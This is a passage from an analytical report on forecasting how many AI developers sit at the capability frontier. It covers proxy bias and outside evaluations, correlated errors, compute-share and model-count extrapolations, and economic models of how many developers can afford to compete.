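where r₁₂ is the correlation between indicators 1 and 2, and so on. Ignoring signs, the correlations in the GDP data give 0.85 × 0.67 / 0.73, or 78%. (The published model is more general, since it lets the errors of the two GDP estimates overlap.)

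In AI, an error that depends on capability arises when a developer withholds its best models. The better the unreleased model, the more the public test score understates the developer's capability. Withholding a model also distorts the public value of METR's time horizon, so the time horizon is a weaker third indicator than its fit with the capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests, though those scores explain 85% of the variation in its logarithm. Chip counts are much noisier, but withholding a model doesn't distort them, which is a reason to keep them in the statistical model even when test scores are available.

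### Outside tests as anchors

A forecaster can use a third indicator to see how noisy a proxy is, but measuring the proxy's bias requires anchor cases, which are models whose capability the forecaster knows fairly well from a better source. The best anchors are released models that outsiders have tested on unpublished tasks, using the same software and computing budget for every model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Relying on DeepSeek's figures would have made the lag look about six months too short. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to rule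 out a faulty setup.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides a second anchor. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

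| Coding test | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench | Private | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Tuning to public benchmarks probably explains only part of the wider gap, because Opus 4.8 also goes from 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 to 17 behind. The two tests involve different kinds of work, and GPT-5.5 may be very good at the kind in the private test.

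An anchor is therefore a better measurement, but it can still be wrong. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on its own scale, with a 95% interval of 28 points either side of DeepSeek's score. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tests, which made a difference of six months. Outsiders also can't inspect the private tasks.

Even a rough estimate of bias can change a forecast a lot. Suppose another developer's own results put it 2 months behind the leader, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. Taken at face value, those results give it a 75% chance of being within 3 months of the leader. With so few anchors, a forecaster might put the bias at 4 months, with a standard deviation of 3. This is a judgement, not an estimate from the two cases. Adding this bias to the reported lag gives a corrected lag of 6 months, with a standard deviation of √(1.5²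 + 3²), or 3.4, and the chance falls to 19%.

Both anchors are Chinese open-weight models, so applying the same correction to a closed American developer would be risky. Some unreleased models can also serve as anchors, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

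### From developers to a count

Suppose that, after the first stage, five developers have chances of 0.98, 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20 of being at the frontier. These numbers are invented, although the fourth matches the 30% from the weighting example. The expected number of developers at the frontier is the sum of these chances, 3.13.

To get the probability of each count, the forecaster can add the developers one at a time. If the errors are independent, adding a developer with chance p gives

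new chance of k = old chance of k × (1 − p) + old chance of k − 1 × p

With only the first two developers, the chance that both are at the frontier is 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931, and the chance that exactly one is at the frontier is 0.068. Adding the third developer makes the chance of exactly two 0.931 × 0.30 + 0.068 × 0.70, or 0.327.

| Developers included | 0 or 1 at the frontier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
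| First two | 0.069 | 0.931 | | | |
| First three | 0.021 | 0.327 | 0.652 | | |
| First four | 0.015 | 0.235 | 0.554 | 0.196 | |
| All five | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.490 | 0.267 | 0.039 |

Three developers each have a better than even chance of being included in the count, and three is also the most likely count. But there is about a 50% chance that the count is some other number.

The calculation also gives a chance of about 0.0002 that no developer is at the frontier, which is impossible because one of them must have the best model. The error is tiny here, but it shows that the developers' chances can't be independent.

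### Errors that affect several developers

The main reason they aren't independent is that forecasters measure every lag from the same leader. If the leader is better than it appears, all the others are further behind. Let σ_L be the standard deviation of the error in the leader's score and σ_F that of each follower's. Even if the scores' errors are independent, the errors in two followers' gaps have a correlation of

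σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_F²)

which is 0.5 when all the scores are equally uncertain.

Forecasters can easily misjudge the leader because developers may use a model internally before announcing it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, almost half of the 3.5 points in a three-month margin.

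A simple way to include this kind of error is to split the forecast into two states. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader has an unreleased model well ahead of its public one. The chances below are again invented, and each developer's average chance across the two states is the same as before.

| Overall chance | If the leader is as it appears | If the leader is further ahead |
|---|---|---|
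| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Within each state, the forecaster can treat the remaining errors as independent and add the developers one at a time. The last column averages the results for the two states.

| Number at the frontier | All errors independent | Leader as it appears | Leader further ahead | Two states combined |
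|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Expected count | 3.13 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 3.13 |

The expected count is still 3.13, but the chance of exactly three falls from 49% to 35%, and the chance of five more than doubles. The standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.0. About half of the variance now comes from not knowing which state is real, so one fact about the leader's unreleased models would improve this forecast more than better data on any one follower.

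Re-estimating the index can have a similar effect. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two reference scores that set the ECI's scale. If a revision stretched the scale by 10%, a developer 3.3 points behind would become 3.6 points behind. A forecaster who still equated 3.5 points with three months would wrongly exclude it, along with any other developer just inside the cutoff.

Estimates that rely on the same source also share its errors. Epoch AI's compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic both use power figures that OpenAI supplied. If those figures were for whole buildings, using compute as a proxy for capability would make both companies look more capable, relative to other developers, than they are.

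With more than one or two shared errors, simulation is easier than listing states. In each run, the forecaster draws every shared quantity once and applies it to all the developers it affects, then draws the separate errors. The forecaster then finds the best model and counts the developers within the margin, including the leader, so the count is always at least one. The probability of each count is the fraction of runs that produce it. Epoch AI links some errors this way in its compute model, for example by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between Google DeepMind's share of the computing that Google Cloud uses and its share of the rest.

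### The HHI under uncertainty

Uncertainty about developers' shares can also make an estimate of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) too low. Suppose one of two developers has 60% of their combined compute and the other has 40%, but the forecaster doesn't know which is which. The best estimate for each is 50%, which gives an HHI of 5,000. But the true HHI is 60² + 40², or 5,200, whichever developer is bigger.

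The general rule, with shares in percentage points, is

expected HHI = HHI of the expected shares + sum of the variances of the shares

This follows because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. In the example, each share is 10 points away from its expected value, so each variance is 100 and together they add 200.

The median estimates of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's methodology give an HHI of about 2,210, or 2,219 with the announcement's slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the standard deviations of the shares range from about 1 percentage point for SpaceXAI to 6 for Google DeepMind. The sum of their variances, about 90, raises the expected HHI to roughly 2,300 and lowers the corresponding effective number of developers from 4.5 to 4.3. Errors common to all five estimates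 would raise the expected HHI much less.

The correction applies when the estimates are best guesses and the true values are scattered around them, which is how Epoch AI presents its intervals. Raw measurements need the opposite correction. If two developers are equal but a noisy survey puts them at 60% and 40%, the measured HHI is 5,200 and the true one is 5,000, so the forecaster should subtract the variance of the measurement error. Comparing raw measurements from one year with best guesses from another could therefore show a change in concentration that never happened.

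### Models and forecasters

A formal model still depends on judgement. Epoch AI calls its range for Google DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess" and describes its estimate of Meta's split as "vibe-sy". But a model lets other people see these guesses, change one and find out how much the answer moves. It also handles arithmetic that is hard to do mentally, such as working out how much a shared error widens the distribution.

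Informed forecasters can use facts that the model has no variable for, such as a delayed release or an important team leaving. Epoch AI mentions that some observers think Google's confidence in DeepMind has eroded in 2026, which could affect how much compute DeepMind gets. A model built on 2025 data would not reflect this change. But forecasters who all read the same press report will share its errors, so their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

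It makes sense to ask forecasters for the inputs, such as the likely bias of a proxy or the chance that the leader has a much better unreleased model, and to combine them in the forecasting model. Forecasters can also estimate the number of developers directly, as a check. If the two answers differ a lot, the first step is to look for a fact that only one of them takes into account. If the difference remains, averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the counts. For example, if the most likely count is four according to the model and two according to the forecasters, averaging the counts gives three, which is not the most likely count in either forecast. Averaging the probabilities keeps both two and four in the combined forecast.

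Disagreement between proxies needs similar care, because the precision formula gives the combined estimate the same standard deviation whether the two readings are identical or a year apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2 months behind on its developer's tests and 8 months behind on CAISI's. If each reading had a standard deviation of 1.5 months, the formula would give a lag of 5 months with a standard deviation of 1.1 months, and only a 3% chance that the model was within 3 months of the leader.

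But two readings with errors of that size should typically differ by about 2 months, and these differ by 6. At least one of them must be biased or much less precise than assumed. One remedy is to multiply the combined standard deviation by the ratio of the actual difference to the expected one, here about 2.8. That raises the standard deviation to 3 months and the chance to 25%.

If the forecaster has a good idea which proxy is wrong, it's better to use two states again. With an 80% chance that CAISI's reading is right and a 20% chance that DeepSeek's is, the chance of being within three months is 15%. The most likely lag is then around 8 months, with a smaller peak around 2 months. The formula's best estimate of 5 months falls between these peaks and is less likely than either.

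## Extrapolating model counts and compute shares

The methods so far estimate how many developers are at the frontier now. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 also needs a projection. Two forecasts from spring 2025 project the number of AI models whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) covers the years to 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers those to 2030. Both are meant to help regulators see how many models a rule would cover. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US rule from the last days of the Biden administration used 10²⁶.

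### Dividing up the world's AI compute

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute used for AI and divide it among models:

1. They project the total. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, but a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean has AI compute growing only 3.4-fold a year. They give Dean's figure three times the weight, which makes 4.1-fold.
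2. They assume that 40% of the total trains released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest serves users and runs experiments.
3. They draw the largest model share at random. This is the fraction of the year's training compute for released models that goes into the largest one, so it fixes the size of the largest run.
4. They spread the training compute over model sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023.
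5. They draw models of random size from each size range until its compute runs out, then count the models above the threshold. Repeating the whole process 1,000 times gives a median and a 90% interval.

In 2023, for example, released models took 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Google's Gemini Ultra was the largest at 5 × 10²⁵, so the largest model share was 37%.

The historical pattern in step 4 is

fraction of compute in models of relative size m or smaller = mᵏ

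where m is a model's training compute divided by that of the largest model, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest get 10% of the compute, and the other 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of it.

The 40% in step 2 may be much too high. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute, implies only 5–7% of all its compute. Kumar and Manning tested a higher training share, of 70–90%, and the median for models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 rose from 24 to 34. A lower share would reduce it. (They print identical results for this test and for one that gives smaller models more compute, so one of the two tables must be a mistake. The numbers fit the training-share test better, because they start at about twice the baseline.)

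### The largest model share as an assumption about concentration

If the largest model share is 0.5, at most two runs of that size can take place in a year, because each uses half of that year's compute. A share of 0.05 allows up to twenty. Kumar and Manning therefore treat the share as a measure of how concentrated large-scale development is. The measure is rough because a single developer could be responsible for several of the twenty runs.

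The share also determines how many somewhat smaller models there are. When k is 1, the pattern in step 4 implies that

number of models above 1/r of the largest ≈ ln(r) / largest model share

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is 2.3 divided by the share, which gives about 5 models at a share of 0.5 and 46 at 0.05. Kumar and Manning get 5 and 56 in their example because they treat every model in a size range as average-sized.

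The share was 46% in 2020, when GPT-3 was the largest model, 15% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024. To reproduce past years, Kumar and Manning drew the share uniformly from 5% to 50%, with a median of 27.5%. For 2025–2028 they kept the same limits but used a lognormal distribution that favours low values, with a median of about 16%, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. They gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers.

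Under the formula, this change raises the typical number of models within a factor of ten of the largest from 8 to 15. The simulations give nearly the same result, with medians of 9 a year for 2021–2023 and 14 to 16 a year for 2025–2028. The forecast of a more crowded frontier therefore comes almost entirely from assuming this change.

The tilt matters less for a fixed threshold. Without it, the median number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would be 21 instead of 24 at the end of 2026, and 68 instead of 81 at the end of 2028.

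### Starting from the largest run

Epoch AI works in the opposite direction. It projects the compute of the largest run, then decides separately how many other models there will be and how close they will come to it. The method has six inputs, three of which differ between scenarios:

| Input | Conservative, 2030 | Median, 2030 | Aggressive, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware investment for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
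| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Computing speed per dollar | Grows about 1.3-fold a year | Same | Same |
| Length of the largest run | 100 days at first, then growing about 13% a year | Same | Same |
| Spread of compute over models | Pattern of 2010–2024 | Same | Same |

Epoch AI calculates the compute of the largest training run from investment, hardware speed per dollar and run length; in the median scenario, it grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then adjusts the historical distribution of model sizes so that the chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and draws that year's models from the adjusted distribution.

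The number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, like Kumar and Manning's largest model share, measures how concentrated training compute is. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest, so the largest model share is about 20%. For that share, the formula gives 11 or 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and Epoch AI's count is 11. The two forecasts therefore make similar assumptions about concentration in the median case, but Epoch AI's scenarios with 3 and 56 models correspond to shares outside Kumar and Manning's range of 5% to 50%.

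Epoch AI has little evidence for choosing among 3, 11 and 56. Three is the historical median, 11 continues a weak upward trend since 2010, and 56 is a fixed 18% of the aggressive scenario's total, which Epoch AI chose partly to match an earlier forecast by its own staff. The aggressive scenario's training runs would also need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, roughly the highest forecast of power demand for all AI uses, while the median scenario's would need about 50. This power requirement is a good reason to give 56 much less weight than 3 or 11.

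The choice has a large effect on the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at first, but a small one by 2030. After 2028, the largest runs are far above 10²⁶ FLOP in all three scenarios, so most models over the threshold are far below the frontier. The number of models over the threshold in 2030 would therefore be a very poor measure of how many developers are competing for the lead.

### The forecasts and their tests on past years

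The table shows the total number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP released by each date. Epoch AI gives most of its figures for the start of a year, and the table lists these under the end of the previous year.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median | 90% interval | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | 10 | |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | 30 | 10–80 |
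| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 | 80 | |
| 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | | |
| 2029 | | | 235 | 61–528 |

The medians are close for 2025 and 2026 but diverge afterwards. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their early agreement isn't independent confirmation. Kumar and Manning's result also depends on how they weight the two growth rates in step 1. Their median for the end of 2026 is 18 if the historical rate gets a tenth of the weight and 31 if it gets half.

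Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, using three fixed thresholds and three distances from the largest run. All 24 of the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023, which includes the test years. In four of the 24 cases, the method predicted zero models and there were none. Many of the intervals are also wide. For 2023, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 5 to 35, and the actual number was 11.

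Epoch AI's test is more demanding because it withholds later data from the method. The method's predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across the four highest thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. Epoch AI's median forecast has about 20 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, so an error of 5 would be a quarter of the total. The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it doesn't measure how well Epoch AI can forecast investment.

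### Checking the forecasts against the record

Kumar and Manning put the number of public models above 10²⁶ FLOP at two in April 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and brings the total to at least three. Three is the bottom of their interval for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's figure of 10.

The true number could be much higher. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had grown 4.6-fold in the following year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, one of them would have reached 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either developers slowed down or they stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell. Reduced disclosure is at least part of the explanation, because none of the closed models from 2026 in Costa's sample has a compute estimate. Epoch AI also says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

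The database can therefore give only a lower bound. If K models have estimates above the threshold and U models have no estimate, the true count is between K and K + U. Suppose that at the end of 2026 there are 5 known models above 10²⁶ and 20 closed models without estimates. The true count is then between 5 and 25. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 12 to 38 would be right if at least seven of the 20 closed models were above the threshold, even though the known count of 5 is below that interval.

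Missing compute estimates affected model counts even before developers became as secretive as they are now. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10²³ FLOP and another 94 that probably did. Leaving out those 94 would have reduced the count by 43%.

Lower thresholds are easier to check because more of the models above them have estimates. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 (33 in its published analysis). If new ones kept appearing at the 2024 rate of about two a month, there would have been about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches Kumar and Manning's median of 45 (interval 32 to 64). But this figure assumes the 2024 rate held for the last six months of 2025, and isn't an actual count.

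Forecasters can fill gaps in compute data by inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did for some models above 10²⁵ FLOP. This works badly when training methods change. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute, so an estimate based on its scores would have been too high. Using such estimates to test how well compute predicts capability would also be circular.

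Even a model with a compute estimate may be counted on the wrong side of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. If a "Likely" estimate is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and we treat the factor of 10 as a 90% interval, there is a 31% chance that the true figure is below the threshold. GPT-5 took about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold.

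### From models to developers

A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to pass as developers accumulate chips. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. That is 5% of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers with estimates, had at the end of 2025. A developer can therefore train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and still be far from the frontier.

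Counting models relative to the largest run avoids this problem, but a tenth of the largest run is a generous cutoff. By the formula based on Meta's Llama models, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about eight months, and a three-month margin corresponds to a factor of only 2.4. With a largest model share of 16%, the formula gives five or six models a year within a factor of 2.4 of the largest, compared with 15 within a factor of ten.

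Some of those models will come from the same developer. Suppose N models are near the frontier and each has a probability pᵢ of coming from developer i. If the models are independent, the expected number of developers with at least one is

the sum over all developers of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

| Invented field | Developers expected from 15 models | Developers expected from 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers with 10% each | 7.9 | 9.6 |
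| Three developers with 25% each and five with 5% each | 5.6 | 6.9 |

Fifteen models could come from about six developers or about eight, depending on how evenly releases are divided. Either way, doubling the number of models adds fewer than two developers, because most of the extra models come from developers that already had one. A forecast that the number of models will triple is therefore not a reason to expect the number of developers to triple.

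To estimate the probabilities, a forecaster needs to know who developed each model above the cutoff. Epoch AI's database records this, and the copy hosted by DataHub lists fields for organisation, publication date and training compute. For past years, a forecaster could compare the number of models above a cutoff with the number of organisations that developed them. For 2026, the same calculation would leave out Anthropic, which releases only closed models, unless somebody estimated those models' training compute.

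The forecaster also needs rules for models with several developers, companies that merge (as xAI did with SpaceX), and modified versions of existing models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, whereas guidelines for the EU's AI Act count a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. How modified versions are counted can change the number of models a lot without changing the number of developers.

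Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. The historical ratio of developers to models would be a useful start, but it can't show whether developers will be able to afford the next generation of training runs.

### Extrapolating a share of the world's compute

The division of compute is easier to project than the number of developers, at least for a few years. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so they grow a third faster. After t years,

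share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles from 20% to 40% in about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year. If the two companies are the same size, their contribution to the HHI rises from 200 points at a 20% share to 3,200 points at 80%.

The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates:

| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years for the share to double | Share after five years |
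|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 7.3 | 32% |
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 3.8 | 50% |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 84% |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | Impossible, as it reaches 100% after 3.7 years |

Both growth rates are estimates. If each could be up to 10% too high or too low, the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8 years. The starting share matters less. The chip estimates for December 2025 give the two companies between 18% and 24% of the world's operating compute, depending on how long new chips take to install. Starting from those figures instead of 20%, the companies would pass 80% in 4.1 to 5.1 years.

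More recent data leave the gap just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is slower than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI also finds that spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, or 3.4-fold combined when weighted by the compute each had at the end of 2025. If a dollar buys the same amount of compute every year, their combined share doubles in 2.6 years. If it buys 30% more each year, as it has in the past, their compute grows 4.4-fold a year and their share doubles in 1.3 years. Rental prices rose in 2026, which supports the 2.6-year estimate for now.

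The same method can project which of the two will have more compute. If OpenAI's compute triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples, Anthropic overtakes OpenAI around April 2027. But the estimates of how much compute each had in December 2025 are so imprecise that, even if these growth rates are exactly right, the 90% interval for the crossover date runs from before December 2025 to late 2028.

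### Why the growth in share cannot continue

The formula can't hold beyond 5.6 years, when the two companies' share reaches 100%, but the illustration becomes implausible well before that. When the two companies have 20% of the total, everyone else's compute has to grow 2.75-fold over the next year for the total to triple. When they have 60%, it has to grow only 1.5-fold. Once they have more than two thirds, which takes a little over four years, everyone else's compute has to shrink. At 75%, it has to fall to zero within a year.

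Projecting the two groups separately is more realistic. If the two companies' compute keeps quadrupling each year and everyone else's keeps growing 2.75-fold, their share after five years is 62% instead of 84%. But the world total then has to grow faster each year, from 3-fold at the start to 3.5-fold by the fifth year.

That would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Keeping up 4-fold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It also finds some evidence that growth in new capacity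 has weakened since 2024, although the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Over the next two or three years, though, the two companies could still increase their share. That is a reason to doubt Kumar and Manning's forecast, which leans towards more developers. If the companies' share of the world's compute doubled and they put the same fraction of it into their largest runs, the largest model share would also roughly double, from 16% to 32%. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest would then fall from 15 a year to 7. Neither change would happen if the companies used most of the extra compute to serve customers.

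## Predicting how many developers can afford to stay

To predict how many developers will be able to pay for the next generation of training runs, a forecaster has to compare what a developer can earn from customers with what it must spend to stay near the frontier. Past trends in models and chips can't provide this number.

### A simple entry model

Suppose customers spend a fixed total S each year on AI models. Each of N identical developers pays a fixed cost F for research and training, plus a cost c for each unit of service it sells. In the standard model of quantity competition, each developer chooses how much to supply given what the others supply, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total supply.

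1. If total supply is Q, the price is S/Q.
2. A developer that supplies more sells more, but it also lowers the price of everything it already sells. Its profit is highest when price × (1 − 1/N) = c.
3. Serving customers therefore uses up a fraction 1 − 1/N of its revenue, and it keeps the other 1/N. Its revenue is S/N, so it earns S/N² before paying F.
4. Developers enter as long as S/N² is at least F, so the number that survive is √(S/F), rounded down.

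If total revenue S is $100 billion and each developer's fixed cost F is $4 billion, five developers can afford to stay. Each has $20 billion of revenue and keeps $4 billion after paying to serve customers, just enough to cover F. With a sixth developer, each would keep only $2.8 billion, which is less than F.

| Customer spending S | Fixed cost F | Developers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 |
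| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 |

A market four times as large supports only twice as many developers if F stays the same, and no more than before if F also quadruples.

S was between $105 billion, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and $200 billion, an outside estimate for all generative AI. The low value for F is $12 billion a year, because Anthropic spent at least that much on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The high value is about $26 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached in the third quarter if the same share of its compute bill went to research. The model then gives between two developers (√(105/26)) and four (√(200/12)). This matches the defensible counts for late 2026, but partly by luck, because F leaves out researchers' pay and the larger S includes products other than models.

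The model also works when developers have different costs and therefore different market shares. A developer with a fraction s of the market earns S × s² before subtracting F, so halving its share cuts those earnings by three quarters. If S is $200 billion and F is $12 billion, a developer needs about 24% of the market to break even. A developer with 10% earns $2 billion before F and loses $10 billion after it.

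The predicted profit margins are much less accurate. With N equal competitors, each developer should keep 1/N of its revenue after serving costs, but Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 12% in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. By that formula, the number of equal competitors would have fallen from about eight to barely more than one, which didn't happen. A chip shortage more likely explains the rise, since Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. The company warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives.

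How developers compete matters as much as S and F. If customers treated all models as interchangeable and always bought the cheapest, developers would cut prices down to the cost of serving. None could recover F, and in the long run only one would survive. Fierce price competition is therefore a reason to expect fewer developers later.

### When developers choose the fixed cost

Each developer sets its own F when it chooses how much to spend on making its model better than its rivals'. The economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because the firm chooses it, and sunk because the firm can't get the money back. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he studied food and drink industries and found that those with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even in large countries.

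Suppose that making a model 1% better, in terms of what customers will pay for, costs β% more. Developers decide whether to enter, then choose quality, then compete on quantity. Ignoring whole numbers, the number that break even satisfies

(N − 1)² / N = β / 2

Customer spending S cancels out, so two developers survive if β is 1 and four survive if β is 4.5, whether the market is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. Each developer spends more in the larger market.

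This still predicts an exact number, which depends on the details of the model. Sutton's more general result is a lower bound on concentration and needs only two conditions. Suppose the leading developer has a share s of sales and spends F on quality, and a newcomer that spent K times as much on quality could earn a fraction a of the whole market's sales, before subtracting that spending.

- If no newcomer is doing this, it must not pay, so a × S is at most K × F.
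- The leader has to cover its costs, so F is at most s × S.

Together these mean that s is at least a/K. If a newcomer could earn 40% of the market's sales by spending twice as much as the leader, the leader's share must be at least 20%. If its share were smaller, the leader would be spending so little relative to the market that a newcomer would outspend it.

A bound suits AI because a forecaster can't observe most of what a point prediction needs, such as how developers would respond to a rival's price cut or how much customers think their models differ. The bound holds for any combination of these details that satisfies the two conditions. But it is a weak forecast, because a leading share of at least 20% is compatible with five equal developers, with a monopoly, or with one large developer and forty tiny ones. The forecaster also has to estimate a and K.

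### How well the bound fits AI

Sutton's argument holds only if a developer can improve quality by spending more. Meta and xAI have spent billions without reaching the lead, and ten times the compute yields only about eight months of progress, so trying to overtake the leader by outspending it is expensive and may not work. But customers may pay far more for a slightly better model when the improvement makes a new kind of work possible, as it did with coding agents.

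F also has to grow with the market. Anthropic's compute for research grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew 14-fold, so F fell from about 103% of revenue to 36%. In the simple entry model this would make room for more developers. It may be temporary, because chips take a long time to arrive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its revenue at the second quarter's pace. (That compute will serve customers as well as research.)

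A better model must also win customers across much of the market. AI fits this condition well because one general-purpose model can write code, edit text and plan holidays.

The theory's assumption that rivals have to pay for their own quality fits frontier AI least well. Followers learn from published methods, hire the leader's staff and train their models on its outputs. A newcomer that outspent everyone might keep its lead for only a few months, so *a* could be quite low. The theory gives a good reason to doubt that the frontier will fragment into dozens of equal developers, but forecasters can't use it to decide whether to expect two or six.

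### Economies of scale against fast followers

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two. They pointed to economies of scale, because training costs are high and serving costs are low, and to economies of scope, because the same model can serve many industries with little adaptation. They noted that, on cost alone, a single producer would be efficient, since developers training models for the same tasks duplicate one another's spending. They considered network effects minor, and expected early leaders to keep their advantage only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution.

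Fourteen months later, the same economists described a very different market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached third place on Chatbot Arena within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration, and worried that it could tip towards one provider.

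The 16 developers that had passed GPT-4 are weaker evidence that many developers were at the frontier than they seem. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and a developer could pass it and still be well behind the best model. At the Elo ratings Korinek and Vipra give, users would have preferred the best model to the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time.

The most direct reply to the natural monopoly argument comes from Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They make four main points:

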